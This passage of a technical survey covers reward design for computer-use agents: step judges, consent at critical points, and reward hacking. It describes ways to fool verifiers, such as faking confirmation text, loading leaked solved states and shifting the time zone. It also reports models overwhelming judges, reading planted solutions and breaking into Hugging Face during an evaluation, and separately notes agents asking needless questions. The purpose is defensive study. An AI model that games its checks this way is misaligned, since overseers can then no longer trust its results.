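3. A judge reads the instruction, the earlier actions and the proposed action, with its target marked on the screenshot. It gives 1 if the action would help with the task and 0 if not.
4. Training compares the proposals for that state with one another and updates the agent. The updated agent then collects new states, for ten rounds in all.

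At the dialog in the meeting task, the agent might make eight proposals, three to click "Send" and five to click "Don't send". If the judge scores them correctly, the "Send" proposals get an advantage of about +1.29 and the others about −0.77. This doesn't affect the correct clicks that led to the dialog, even if the original attempt failed. However, the judge isn't shown what an action does, so its score for a proposal to press Enter depends on a guess about which button is selected. *ClawGUI* (2026) instead judges actions after the agent has carried them out, using screenshots from before and after.

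Training on states the agent reached itself also matters. Expert recordings rarely include a calendar open to the wrong week with a half-finished duplicate of a meeting, so an agent trained on them gets little practice at recovering from its mistakes.

He et al. compared PRO-CUA with two other methods that start from the same models and collect new attempts in each round. One imitates the agent's successful attempts. The other, like PRO-CUA, uses reinforcement learning on single steps, but it rewards proposed actions for matching the action in a successful attempt. On WebVoyager, the 4-billion-parameter model started at 27.5% and reached 29.7% with imitation, 34.7% with matching and 42.4% with PRO-CUA. The 8-billion-parameter model started at 25.6% and reached 31.8%, 33.8% and 43.2%, respectively. PRO-CUA's advantage was smaller on Online-Mind2Web, where the 4-billion-parameter model did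 slightly worse with it (28.8%) than with matching (29.9%). The training tasks were derived from WebVoyager, which may explain part of the difference between the benchmarks. GPT-5 decided which attempts had succeeded.

In a further test that used only states from successful attempts, rewards from two different judges led to success rates of 36.6% and 36.8%, compared with 34.7% for matching. Replacing the matching rule with a judge therefore added about two points, and most of the remaining gain probably comes from the states in failed attempts, which both baselines discard. The experiment supports judging steps over matching them, but it doesn't show whether step rewards are better than outcome rewards, because it has no baseline that applies an outcome reward to whole attempts through reinforcement learning.

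### Step rewards against outcome rewards

Two other teams made that comparison directly. Both kept the outcome reward and added a step score to it:

advantage of a step = outcome advantage + 0.5 × standardised step score

The standardised score measures how far the step lies above or below the average for all steps in the group, in standard deviations.

*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Its judge tracks the things the instruction mentions and credits steps that visibly change them. For the meeting request, these might be the event, its new time and the message. The untrained 8-billion-parameter agent succeeded 48.28% of the time, and outcome rewards raised this to 54.31%. With step rewards added, the best versions of four methods reached between 56.03% and 62.28%, and StainFlow scored highest.

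In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on three OSWorld applications. Their judge divides an attempt into subgoals, such as finding the meeting, changing its time and emailing the attendees. It scores each action within its subgoal and each subgoal within the task, then multiplies the two scores. If the agent correctly enters "Friday 10:00" in the budget meeting's form, the action may score well, but the reward is still 0 if the subgoal scores 0. Averaged over three runs, the agent's success rate rose from 22.6% to 30.4% with outcome rewards alone and to 34.5% with these step scores. Step scores from another judge, SeekJudge, raised it to 31.4%.

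Those averages are more trustworthy than the single-run results that Shang and colleagues also report, which are three to six points higher for every method. Hao and colleagues give only one figure per method, so the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

Neither comparison holds total computation equal across methods. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, every method used the same kind of agent and groups of eight attempts, but their method also ran a 27-billion-parameter judge over each attempt. A fairer test would give the outcome-only agent extra attempts that use as much computation as the judge, which might improve its result.

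*AttnSR* (2026) reduces the cost of step rewards by not using a judge. It uses the agent model's attention to estimate which earlier steps mattered. Attention is the set of internal weights that determine how strongly the model's final response draws on each part of its input. On ScienceWorld, a text-based environment, this method improved results at every checkpoint with 29.9% fewer environment interactions. It may not identify important steps as well when the agent has to read screenshots, which the experiment didn't test.

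In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged the step scores over each attempt and added the average to a score for the whole attempt, so every action in an attempt still received the same advantage. They also trained the same agents on the same OSWorld tasks with either a judge's rewards or rewards from the benchmark's own programs, a comparison missing from the VAGEN and VeriCUA experiments. Across two models and three kinds of task, success on test tasks was 3.3 points higher with SeekJudge's rewards than with the programs' rewards (standard error 1.15 points). Two other judges did worse than the programs on average.

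The order was reversed on the training tasks, where Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 56.15% when trained with the programs and 48.91% with SeekJudge. This may be because each kind of task had only 12 to 24 training examples and the program-trained agents overfitted to them. The experiment gives good reason not to assume that programs always make better rewards, but it can't show how much the step scores contributed, because SeekJudge also scored the whole attempt on a graded scale.

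A larger step reward isn't always better. Hao and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for the step score and found that 0.5 worked best. *RSPO* (2026) explains that process rewards can speed up training but may be inconsistent with the outcome reward. For example, an agent could earn high step scores for a sequence of calendar actions but never start on the email that the task also requires.

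The algorithm also needs suitable actions to compare. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) groups actions from different attempts by step number and reports that this works well in practice. But at step 12 one attempt may be in the calendar and another in the mail program, so a difference in their scores may reflect the situation more than the choice of action. PRO-CUA avoids this problem because all its proposed actions start from the same state.

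The best design may also depend on the size of the model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared dense rewards, sparse rewards and a gradual change from one to the other on a travel-planning task, with the same data and training settings. According to the summary in *The Horizon Gap*, smaller models benefited from staged rewards, while larger ones converged faster with simple dense rewards. The three direct comparisons for computer and phone use all trained models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the much larger models that lead the benchmarks.

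### Unusual but valid routes

Step judges may penalise an agent for working in an unexpected way. An agent asked to move the meeting might first open an old email thread to find the invitation, which links directly to the right event. A judge that expects it to open the calendar could call this a distraction. Rewards for fixed milestones have a similar weakness. Hao and colleagues point out that an agent that reaches the same result through search, a share menu or its history may get too little credit because it skipped the planned stages.

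He and colleagues found a possible sign of this. GPT-5-mini approved about 50% of the proposed actions during training, while a much smaller judge approved over 70%. They suggest that the stronger model may have been too strict about valid exploratory actions. They argue that group comparisons cancel differences in strictness, and the two judges did produce almost equally good agents. This argument works if a judge is equally strict about everything, but if it is stricter about one particular route, proposals that take that route will score below the others in their group every time.

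Another approach is to derive the stages from what agents do. ProgRM keeps several recipes for a task, so it can recognise more than one route, but only routes that earlier successful attempts have taken. Shang and colleagues instead identify subgoals from each new attempt. Their judge also writes a preferred procedure for reference, but is not allowed to require the agent to follow it. On CUARewardBench, the judge agreed with human labels on 81.3% of key actions, compared with 73.7% when it used fixed windows of five screenshots instead of subgoals.

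Judges also need to see enough of the later steps. The visit to the old email thread makes sense only once the agent has clicked the link. Hao and colleagues measured the distance between the first and last pieces of evidence that their judge linked to an important step. It averaged more than 7 steps on websites and usually more than 10 on other platforms, so a judge that sees only the neighbouring steps will often miss the evidence that explains a step.

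Step judges still make many mistakes. Wan and colleagues built a benchmark of 278 deliberately difficult tasks and had people label all 5,634 steps, of which about 500 were errors. Their judge found 33.1% of the errors, and 44.5% of the steps it flagged were errors. Shang and colleagues' judge found 57.2% of the errors, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were errors. More than half of the steps flagged by each judge were therefore correct, although the results don't show how many of those belonged to unusual routes.

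He and colleagues argue that training can tolerate such mistakes because it averages many judgements. In *GUI-PRA* (2025), by contrast, a step judge chooses the agent's next action during the task, so a single mistake can send the attempt in the wrong direction. But the evidence doesn't clearly favour training. In a test of single-action prediction, *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) reports a gain of 2.2 points from training on a step judge's rewards and 4.3 points from using the judge to select actions. Averaging also removes only random errors, so it wouldn't correct a judge's systematic bias against one route.

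Keeping the outcome reward partly protects successful but unusual routes from low judge scores. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an outcome advantage of +1.73. Suppose one of them took an unusual route, and the judge scored its steps one standard deviation below average. With the judge's scores weighted at 0.5, those steps would still have a combined advantage of +1.23, so training would reinforce them. If all eight attempts fail, the outcome advantage is zero and the same steps get −0.5, entirely from the judge's scores. This happens most often on hard tasks, where the agent most needs to try unfamiliar routes.

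## Permission, side effects and efficiency in the reward

An attempt can complete the task and still leave the user worse off. Suppose the user already has a call with an outside client on Friday at 10:00. One agent cancels the call, moves the project meeting into that slot and writes to every attendee. Another emails the client without asking the user, proposes a new time for the call and moves the meeting. Both agents fulfill the request but interfere with a client relationship that the user never mentioned.

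The state check described earlier would reject both attempts, because neither change is on its list of permitted ones. But it would also reject an agent that first got the user's permission to cancel the call, since that permission is in the conversation, not the calendar. An agent that stops to ask and gets no answer also scores 0, because the meeting hasn't moved. To separate these attempts, a reward has to account for what the user allowed.

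### Critical points

A critical point is a step where the agent should get the user's consent or missing information before continuing. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds: using personal or sensitive information to complete a transaction, communicating on the user's behalf, and doing something that is hard to reverse. Cancelling the client call and emailing the client are both critical points. Emailing the attendees is too, but the user already gave permission for that in the request.

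The Fara-7B team trained its agent never to cross a critical point. While the team's system generated demonstrations, a supervising model watched for these points, and its warning overrode every other signal. The system then disabled every action except stopping, so that the acting model would write out why it had to stop and Fara-7B could learn from that reasoning. Because no demonstration continued past a critical point, the agent might behave unexpectedly once a user told it to continue.

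Its successor, Fara-1.5, learns to ask for approval and then finish the task. During data generation, a language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions. On live websites, these answers could lead to real purchases or messages, so another model checks each question first and ends the attempt if an answer might have such consequences. The simulated user can still answer harmless questions, such as those about filters or preferences. The agent can therefore practice sending emails after approval only on synthetic websites, where a database reset undoes the effects.

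### Three tests for a demonstration

Awadallah and colleagues use an attempt to train Fara-1.5 only if it passes separate tests of correctness, efficiency and behavior at critical points. The correctness test uses the database comparison described earlier or, on live websites, the Universal Verifier.

A model judge checks each attempt for repeated sequences of actions and single unnecessary actions, then rates its efficiency from 1 to 5. Only attempts rated 4 or 5 pass. An agent that moves the meeting correctly but reopens the event three times to check the time might fail, because a model that imitated it would be slow. A simple limit on the number of steps would take less computation, but harder tasks took more steps in the team's own results, so a limit would discard good demonstrations of hard tasks. The efficiency test could also discourage useful caution. Checking the Sent folder once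 gives a judge evidence that the message was sent, but an overly strict efficiency judge might count the check as unnecessary.

The conduct test starts with three yes/no questions:

1. Has the user given permission for the irreversible action?
2. Has the user given all the details of the task?
3. Has the user supplied the personal details that the task needs?

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight cases. Suppose the project meeting is in a rented room, and the agent has to change the booking by submitting a form on the venue's website. The form has fields for the new time and the organiser's phone number.

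| Permission to submit | New time given | Phone number given | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Ask for the time and number, fill in the form, ask before submitting |
| No | Yes | No | Ask for the number, fill in the form, ask before submitting |
| No | No | Yes | Ask for the time, fill in the form, ask before submitting |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fill in the form, ask before submitting |
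| Yes | No | No | Ask for the time and number, fill in the form, submit |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask for the number, fill in the form, submit |
| Yes | No | Yes | Ask for the time, fill in the form, submit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fill in the form and submit without a pause |

The sixth row is slightly stricter than the version Awadallah and colleagues published, in which the agent fills in what it has been given and submits the form. That works only if the form accepts a blank. Otherwise, the agent would have to ask for the missing number or make one up.

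A model judge decides which case applies from the request and screenshots of the pages the agent visited, because the required fields are often unknown until the form appears. Another check then determines whether the agent behaved as that case requires. An attempt that crosses a critical point without approval is rejected, however good the rest was.

These tests filter GPT-5.4's demonstrations and are not a reinforcement-learning reward. Nothing scores Fara-1.5's own attempts during training, so it cannot learn what the judges miss, but it also is not penalized when it crosses a critical point. Awadallah and colleagues report that the trained Fara-1.5 stops at critical points about as often as Fara-7B did.

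### A benchmark that favoured invented details

WebTailBench, the Fara-7B project's set of 609 tasks on live websites, includes purchases and reservations that often lead to a page asking for the customer's name, address or payment details. If the request didn't include them, a careful agent stops there. The original verifier wrongly penalised that agent for not completing the purchase, even when it could only have done so by inventing the details.

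Such a verifier ranks some agents in the wrong order when used in a benchmark, and it would do more harm as a training reward. If an agent invented a phone number in two of eight attempts and received a reward of 1, but stopped in the other six and received 0, group-relative training would reinforce inventing the number and discourage the careful decision to stop.

In WebTailBench v1.5, Awadallah and colleagues changed the verifier so that stopping counts as success when the agent lacks information it needs to finish legitimately. They also revised 270 tasks with outdated dates or ambiguous wording. On the new version, the 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 model has a process success rate of 64.5% and an outcome success rate of 32.3%. The 27-billion-parameter model reaches 72.9% and 40.2%.

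The correction doesn't test whether the agent asks good questions. No user is present during the automated evaluation, so the software answers every question with the same instruction to continue without inventing anything or crossing a critical point. The verifier gives no credit for asking, and a needless question does the agent little harm. The evaluators removed the option to ask from models that weren't trained to use it.

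### Weighted sums, vetoes and constraints

A developer who wants to use completion, efficiency and conduct in reinforcement learning has to combine them somehow. The obvious way is a weighted sum. Suppose completion counts for 0.6, efficiency for 0.1 and conduct for 0.3, and compare two attempts at the meeting request when the client call is in the way:

| Attempt | Completion | Efficiency | Conduct | Weighted sum |
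|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the client call and finishes the task | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Stops and asks what to do about the call | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

In a group with four attempts of each kind, every cancellation would get an advantage of +1 and every safe stop would get −1, so the agent would learn to cancel the call.

Changing the weights can reverse the order, but it's hard to choose weights that work across tasks. Let w_c be the weight of completion and w_s the weight of conduct, and suppose that going ahead completes the task but causes harm with probability h. Going ahead then has an expected reward of w_c + 0.1 + w_s(1 − h), while stopping earns 0.1 + w_s. The agent does better by going ahead whenever

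h < w_c / w_s

With the weights above, the right-hand side is 2, so going ahead has the higher expected reward even when harm is certain. For the agent to stop at a 5% risk of harm, conduct would need at least 20 times the weight of completion. If the verifier misses half of the harmful actions, the expected penalty halves and the agent will accept twice the risk. Unless the developer gives each kind of harm its own weight, the same ratio applies to a cancelled client call and a misplaced calendar reminder.

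A veto sets the whole reward to 0 if the agent does something forbidden, so the cancellation earns 0. But if the safe stop also earns 0 because the task is incomplete, all the rewards in the group are the same and the agent learns nothing. The veto therefore needs a rule like the one in WebTailBench v1.5, which gives a justified stop a reward of 1. The developer has to define "justified" carefully, or an agent could collect the reward by stopping on every task.

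Rosset and colleagues use both methods in the Universal Verifier. An unrequested side effect lowers the process score according to its severity and almost always makes the outcome score 0. For Fara-1.5's training data, the correctness test on live websites uses the process score and accepts 0.8 or higher, so a demonstration with a minor side effect could pass. On synthetic websites it should fail, because the database must show only the intended change.

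With a separate constraint, completion and conduct never enter the same score:

maximise expected completion, subject to expected violations ≤ a chosen limit

The developer can choose a tolerable average rate of violations instead of guessing the right penalty for each one. During training, the software can then increase the penalty while the agent exceeds that limit and reduce it once the agent is within the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, an agent could stay within it and still cancel a client call every few hundred tasks.

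A stricter constraint removes forbidden actions altogether. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, write the set of allowed actions at time t as

H_t = { a ∈ A(S_t) : a satisfies P_org, P_user and P_task }

where A(S_t) contains the actions available in state S_t, and the three policies come from the organisation, the user and the task. If they conflict, the organisation's rules take precedence, followed by the user's preferences. A company rule against contacting clients without approval would therefore remove the email to the client from the set, even if the task seemed to require it. Enforcing this is difficult for an agent that works by clicking, because the software has to work out what a click at some screen position will do before the click happens.

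A veto with credit for justified stops seems the safest of these schemes for serious and irreversible harm, and a deduction is enough for minor untidiness. This judgement is based only on the arithmetic. Neither Levy and colleagues nor Rosset and colleagues trained agents under the competing schemes to compare them.

### Measuring completion under policy

ST-WebAgentBench uses a veto as its main score. It has 375 tasks in three business applications, with 3,057 policies attached to them, such as asking for confirmation before deleting a record. The agent sees the policies as text at every step. If C_t is 1 when the agent completes task t, and V_t is the number of policy violations,

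completion under policy for task t = C_t if V_t = 0, and 0 otherwise

The three agents that Levy and colleagues tested completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. The rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2% on tasks with a single policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, although the overall completion rate hardly changed. In most violations, the agents acted without consent or went beyond the instructions, for example by making up data.

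A small gap between the two rates doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is careful. The weakest agent completed 12.8% of the tasks and 10.3% under policy. Levy and colleagues attribute this small gap to the agent rarely getting far enough for the policies to apply. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the results are better evidence of the difficulty than of how current agents perform.

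Newer models do much less accidental damage on at least one benchmark of office tasks. According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks in 2024 and caused unintended harm, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26%. Claude Fable 5 completed 98% and caused harm in 1.9%. The GPT-4 figures come from an earlier version of the benchmark and a different agent set-up, but the improvement is far too large for these differences to explain all of it. Across the models tested, those that completed more tasks also did less damage, which suggests that safety doesn't have to come at the expense of capability.

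The rate is higher when tasks contain traps. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that reached the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it was still 8.4% for unambiguous tasks with structural traps. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent successfully uploaded a code repository but published a secret access key with it.

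A completion-under-policy score requires an agent to finish the task as well as obey its prohibitions. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 trials on tasks that had them, and most failures on those tasks came from required work left undone. The score alone would not distinguish an agent that leaves work undone from one that violates prohibitions, so the violation rate has to be reported next to it.

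### Agents that ask too often

An agent asked to move a meeting can avoid nearly every violation by asking the user about every step, even opening the calendar, but answering would take the user longer than moving the meeting. *Affora* (2026), a study of interface design for agents, found that extra confirmation steps increased the resources needed to complete tasks, but it didn't measure how much harm those steps might prevent.

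To detect this failure, designers need tasks in which asking is wrong as well as tasks in which it is right. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, leaves details out of each request. The agent can infer some of them from records of the user's past behaviour, while only the user knows the others. This allows two measurements:

recall = details the agent asked for that only the user knew / all details that only the user knew

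precision = necessary questions / all questions asked

Suppose an agent receives ten versions of the meeting request, and in four of them only the user can decide which meeting to move. An agent that asks one question every time has a recall of 100% but a precision of 40%. On iPrefBench, agents usually ask too rarely, since the best recall under default settings was only 44.3%.

The same agent can ask unnecessary questions and also act on incomplete evidence. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) counts a question as unnecessary if the available evidence already settles everything the action depends on. Some agents asked such questions, yet acted as readily as usual when a tool returned a truncated result that could hide a second matching record. Under one such condition, Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with a cancellation in some runs, and in 63% of those it mentioned the other match only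 afterwards.

The timing of a check also matters. *SEAM* (2026) recreated the exact state in which an agent was about to confirm an action, then either let it continue or first asked the agent itself to answer "SUBMIT" or "STOP". The question reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points. It worked best when the page under review showed the fact that made the action harmful, and changed almost nothing when the agent had read that fact in an email several steps earlier. An earlier email saying that the client call must not move might therefore have little effect by the time the agent reaches the calendar's "Save" button.

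Paired tasks could train an agent to ask only when it needs to. In one version of the meeting request, the client call would already be in the Friday slot, and in the other the slot would be free. If the reward were 1 for asking in the first version and 1 for finishing without a question in the second, an agent that always asked or never asked would earn at most half the available reward.

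## Reward hacking in computer tasks

An agent can also learn to earn reward without doing what the user asked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. In computer use, the proxy is the verifier's score, and the true reward is whether the user got what they wanted.

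Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Suppose a verifier checks only that the project meeting is on Friday at 10:00. One agent does the whole job in half its attempts and nothing in the rest, so its proxy and true rewards are both 0.5. Another does the whole job in 30% of its attempts, moves the meeting without telling anyone in 60%, and does nothing in 10%. Its proxy reward is higher than the first agent's, at 0.9, but its true reward is lower, at 0.3, so the verifier is hackable.

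Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense if the agent can adopt any mixture of behaviours. An expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two rewards use different weights, some change in behaviour will almost always raise one and lower the other. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the agent can choose from only a limited set of policies. This may be one reason a verifier that works for a weak agent fails for a stronger one, which can do more things.

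*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more specifically, as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the agent's true reward below that of a base policy, such as the agent before training. By this definition, an agent whose true reward rose from 0.2 to 0.3 isn't hacking, even if two-thirds of the attempts the verifier accepts leave the attendees uninformed.

### Passes that the agent didn't earn

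Both definitions describe average behaviour, so they give no rule for classifying a single accepted attempt. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a Scale AI study, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed one of five benchmarks of coding, command-line work and tool use. They call a pass unearned if the agent didn't show the ability that the task was meant to test. They count an unearned pass as reward hacking only if there is also evidence of a mechanism (such as a way round the check), of intent, and of relevance to the grade.

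In the meeting example, an agent is reward hacking if it finds the attendee list that the verifier will read, deletes four of the five names and writes only to the remaining person. If it instead overlooks one attendee and passes because the verifier checks only that some message went out, the pass is unearned, but the agent didn't seek out the weakness in the verifier.

An agent can also pass an ambiguous task by guessing. Suppose there are two project meetings on Thursday and the agent moves one without checking which the user meant. Luo and colleagues consider such a pass unearned, but not hacking, if the agent could have found the answer in available evidence, such as an email. If no such evidence exists, the task is flawed.

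Agents passed about 3,400 tasks, counting each task once per model. Luo and colleagues found hacking in 196 of these passes, and another 117 were unearned for other reasons. Of the 196, 138 came from SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair real software projects. A project's saved history often contained the official repair, and agents copied it.

Hacking can reverse a comparison between models. Claude Fable 5 passed 52 of 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and its successor, Fable 5.1, passed only 36. But 39 of Fable 5's passes involved hacking, compared with 4 of Fable 5.1's. Without those, Fable 5 passed 13 tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 32. The 13 probably understates what Fable 5 can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found the answers. The share of passes that involved hacking changed even more across OpenAI's models on this benchmark, from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to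 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and then to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the recent falls to better alignment, because they didn't hold access to project history and the internet constant across runs.

The labels also depend on judgement. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 34 of them about whether the pass was earned, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25, and one researcher was consistently stricter. Intent is especially hard to establish, so *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an exploit only if the agent's commands show intent. It never requires the agent to have stated that intent, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning.

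These distinctions help a developer decide whether to close a loophole, correct a check or reword a task. They matter less during training because, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out, the training algorithm reinforces a hack just as it would a real solution.

### Where the weak points are

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks. They can be grouped by where they occur: the verifier's criteria, the judge model, files or pages that reveal the answer, and the environment itself.

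Criteria can be flawed because they match text crudely or have gaps in their scoring logic. If the meeting verifier searches each attendee's inbox for "Friday 10:00", an agent can pass by sending everyone a list of every half-hour slot in the week. Criteria can also reward the wrong steps. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that overly dense rewards lead to hacking, as with the agent that drags a meeting back and forth to collect a bonus.

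A judge model adds another weakness, because it reads text that the agent can write. An agent could type "All attendees notified" into the description of the calendar event. The words would then appear in the final screenshot, and the judge might mistake them for a confirmation from the calendar software.

Files that reveal the answer are often left over from building the task. For example, if the setup software leaves a copy of the solved calendar and mailboxes on the machine, an agent that finds it can load it in place of the originals and pass without handling the meeting.

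The environment is a weak point if the agent can change something the verifier relies on. Suppose the meeting is on Thursday at 14:00 and the computer's time zone is UTC−8. If the agent switches the computer to UTC+12, the calendar will show the meeting on Friday at 10:00, although it hasn't moved for anybody else. A verifier that calculates the target time using the computer's current time zone will accept this. The agent may still have to email the attendees about the change, but their calendars will show the original time.

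To find out how common such flaws are, Hao Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to look for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The ten included OSWorld and WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. The results don't show how often agents exploit such flaws without being told to look for them.

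### An agent that learned to overwhelm its judge

In at least one published case, an agent found a way to hack its reward during reinforcement learning. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta benchmark set in a simulated phone with email, messaging, calendar and other applications. Its agents call application functions, such as one that sends a message, instead of clicking on screens.

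The verifier compares each state-changing action with a reference action. It requires an exact match for details such as an email's identifier, and a language model judges free text, such as the body of a message. In search tasks, the only action to compare is the agent's final answer to the user, so the reward depends almost entirely on the language model.

When the researchers trained an agent with this verifier, the agent learned to fill its answers to search tasks with increasingly complex strings of code. These overwhelmed the judge, which accepted them as correct. For example, when asked to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events, the agent replied with convoluted conditional statements that didn't name anyone.

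Froger and colleagues added a second check, the same for every task, on the style of the text. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but give no rates from before or after the fix.

In the example, the agent writes in its reasoning only that it can now count the events. It mentions no plan to deceive the judge, so the attempt might not meet Luo and colleagues' requirement of intent, although it clearly fits Skalse and colleagues' definition. An audit that searches for stated intentions could therefore miss behaviour that an agent has learned in training.

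In a set of 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those that Gaia2's verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging alone. But the attempts came from models running the benchmark, not from an agent trained on the verifier's rewards.

An agent that works through the screen could type the same sort of text into an email, but it is unknown whether it would discover the trick as easily.

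### Planted exploits

Most evidence about reward hacking comes from people or models reading through agents' attempts, and these readers can miss hacks. Designers of hack-verifiable environments avoid this problem by planting an exploit and having software record whether the agent uses it.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in 21 text games. The agent could search a simulated file system and find a hidden solution, a bug in the game's code or, in two-player games, the opponent's instructions. Each run consisted of three games and counted as hacking if the agent used an exploit in any of them. The 12 models hacked in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited the planted bugs in 34.8% of runs and read the hidden solutions in 12.7%.

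In further tests on a few of the games, models hacked more as the puzzles became harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking made it less common but didn't eliminate it. In longer runs of ten word puzzles, a model that had used the hidden solution once almost always did so again.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks by adding a folder with the solution and the tests. When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning against unintended solutions lowered the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2. Gemini's rate rose to 59.8%, but this could be chance because each model attempted each task only once per setting. When the instructions named the folder and prohibited reading it, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in no tasks, but Gemini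 still opened them in 16.3%.

The researchers call their rates lower bounds, because an agent may also use exploits that nobody planted. But the rates without a warning may overstate deliberate hacking, because the note in the folder, as printed in the paper, explains what the files are for but doesn't prohibit reading them. In one task, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to start again without it. That looks more like a response to an ambiguous task than an attempt to cheat. Gemini's 16.3% is better evidence of hacking, because the prohibition was explicit in that case.

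Neither test trains the models on the planted exploits, so the rates show how often an agent might find a weak point at the start of training. Even a modest rate would give group-relative training many exploits to reinforce. If an agent uses an exploit in one in six attempts, about 77% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one exploit.

These results come from text games and terminals, and no equivalent test seems to exist for agents that use a graphical interface. The closest is the BenchJack audit of OSWorld and WebArena, but it looks for flaws in the benchmarks and doesn't measure how often agents exploit them. A graphical version would be harder to score, because an agent can see a leaked page that was already on the screen, whereas opening a file takes a deliberate command. A test might therefore plant a page with a distinctive draft of the message to the attendees and check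 whether the agent's email copies its wording.

### How well the defences work

CUA-Gym separates whoever writes the reward from whoever builds the solution, with the aim of producing better criteria. Its comparison runs showed no sign of hacking, but the separation did not prevent the faulty spreadsheet check, and it does not address leaked files or settings that a trained agent can change later.

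Removing access to the answer has more direct support, though from only three tasks, which Luo and colleagues repaired and ran agents on again. With the final repairs, no attempt reached the protected answers, and the judges considered every new pass legitimate. An earlier repair had blocked the recorded exploit but left another copy of a hidden test on the machine, and one of seven new attempts read it. Replaying the old exploit would not have revealed that copy. In another task, three AI models had to build a model of a robot and found a description of it online. After the researchers blocked internet access, only one of the AI models solved the task, in one of its three attempts. Developers therefore also need to check that a repaired task is still solvable.

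Hidden checks make it harder for an agent to tailor its work to the verifier, and some evidence suggests that they reduce hacking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of attempts on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. Luo and colleagues say one possible reason is that the scoring function was visible in the first benchmark. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the check.

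Hiding a check also doesn't stop an agent from trying to find out how it works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand the evaluation's scorer, rather than to steal the answers.

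Using several verifiers helps when they have different weaknesses. In Gaia2, for example, a style check rejected text that had overwhelmed the content judge. Several similar judges offer less protection because they may share a bias.

Developers can also attack a verifier before an agent trains on it. In Luo and colleagues' method, one model looks for exploits, another repairs the verifier, and a third confirms that honest solutions still pass. This cut the success rate of attacks on KernelBench, a programming benchmark, from 62% to 0%. A similar repair process in BenchJack fully patched OSWorld and WebArena within three rounds. A different attacker, or the same one with more effort, might still succeed. Xiaomi's MiMo team also uses the approach for training, with an agent that searches the prepared environments for leaks.

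Audits of high-scoring attempts can detect hacking, but they reduce it only if the developer then withdraws the reward or closes the loophole. The small digit experiment by Moya and colleagues showed that audits can steer training away from accepted errors, but nobody seems to have repeated it with computer-use agents. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that all four of the developer's agent benchmarks were open to hacking. The developer removed leaked project histories from the affected benchmarks and had a model judge and people review the runs. The reviewers found no significant hacking, but without a comparison run on the unrepaired versions, it isn't clear how much the repairs prevented.

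An audit for reward hacking has to cover the whole trajectory. *BenchShield* (2026) found hacking in 314 of the 456 attempts it examined, usually in the middle of a run, after the agent had done some legitimate work. A scan of the starting state or a check of the final answer would have missed it. Ordinary records almost never showed whether an exploit had affected the reward, so developers have to record what the verifier read as well as what the agent did. In the time-zone example, they would log the setting at the start of the attempt and again when the verifier reads it.

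## How simulated computers and websites are built

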